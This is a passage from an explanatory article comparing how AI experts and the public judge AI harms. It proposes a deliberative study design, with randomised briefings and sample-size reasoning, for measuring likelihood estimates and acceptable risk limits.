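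The Delphi experts also estimated harm over five years, while the Americans in Stanford HAI's figures looked 20 years ahead. The experts received definitions of each risk, saw other people's reasons and had two chances to change their minds. Poll respondents usually answer once, without preparation. If the Delphi panel seems more worried about concentrated power than the public does, that may be because its members had read an argument about it.

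The samples differ as well. Pollsters try to match the whole population of one country, but researchers can't sample AI experts the same way because no complete list of them exists. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed nearly 100,000 published researchers around the world, and fewer than 8 per cent completed the survey. They compared the answers with those from a national survey the year before. They found no major differences between UK researchers and the rest, which makes the comparison more credible, but they still warn against reading it too precisely.

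### A study that could compare them

A better study would give experts and the public the same descriptions of harm. These might include an engineered epidemic, a cyberattack on hospitals, loss of control over an AI system, mass unemployment, concentration of power and a long decline in trust in news. The description of unemployment would specify a case, such as the loss of two million jobs within five years, so that everyone considers the same one.

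Organisers would choose members of the public by lottery in several countries and pay them to attend. They would choose experts at random from published lists that included labour economists, epidemiologists and election researchers as well as AI specialists, and record any financial interest in AI companies. Both groups would answer these questions for each harm:

- How likely is it over the next five years?
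- How bad would it be compared with the other harms?
- What is the highest chance of it that you would accept, given a stated list of benefits?
- Who should set that limit?

Half of each group, chosen at random, would then spend a weekend reading evidence, questioning specialists and discussing the harms in small groups. Afterwards, everyone would answer the same questions again. Changes in the answers of those who did not attend would show how much opinions had changed for other reasons, such as a major AI incident in the news. Experts would have to deliberate too, because otherwise the researchers would be comparing the public's considered views with the experts' first reactions.

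Asking people how likely a harm is, and separately how much risk they would accept, would show what kind of disagreement remained. Suppose that before the weekend the public put the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 10 per cent and the experts put it at 1 per cent. If the public's estimate then fell to 2 per cent, most of that gap came from a lack of information. But suppose the public would accept a chance of only 1 in 100,000, while the experts would accept 1 in 10,000. If this difference remained after the discussion, public input would make the limit ten times stricter. If the two groups accepted the same limit, public input would mainly add legitimacy.

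The study would need more people than a typical citizens' assembly has. With 150 members of the public and 300 experts, a difference of up to about ten percentage points in their answers to a yes-or-no question could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 members of the public, that margin would fall to about six points.

The organisers' choice of evidence could also influence the result. If AI specialists wrote all the briefing material, the public might move towards their views because it had heard only their case. To guard against this, supporters of short and long lists of risks could each write a version, and the organisers could give different versions to different groups. If people's limits depended heavily on which version they had read, a regulator could not treat either answer as the public's settled view. The researchers should test both versions on experts too, since the experts'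 limits might be just as easy to move.
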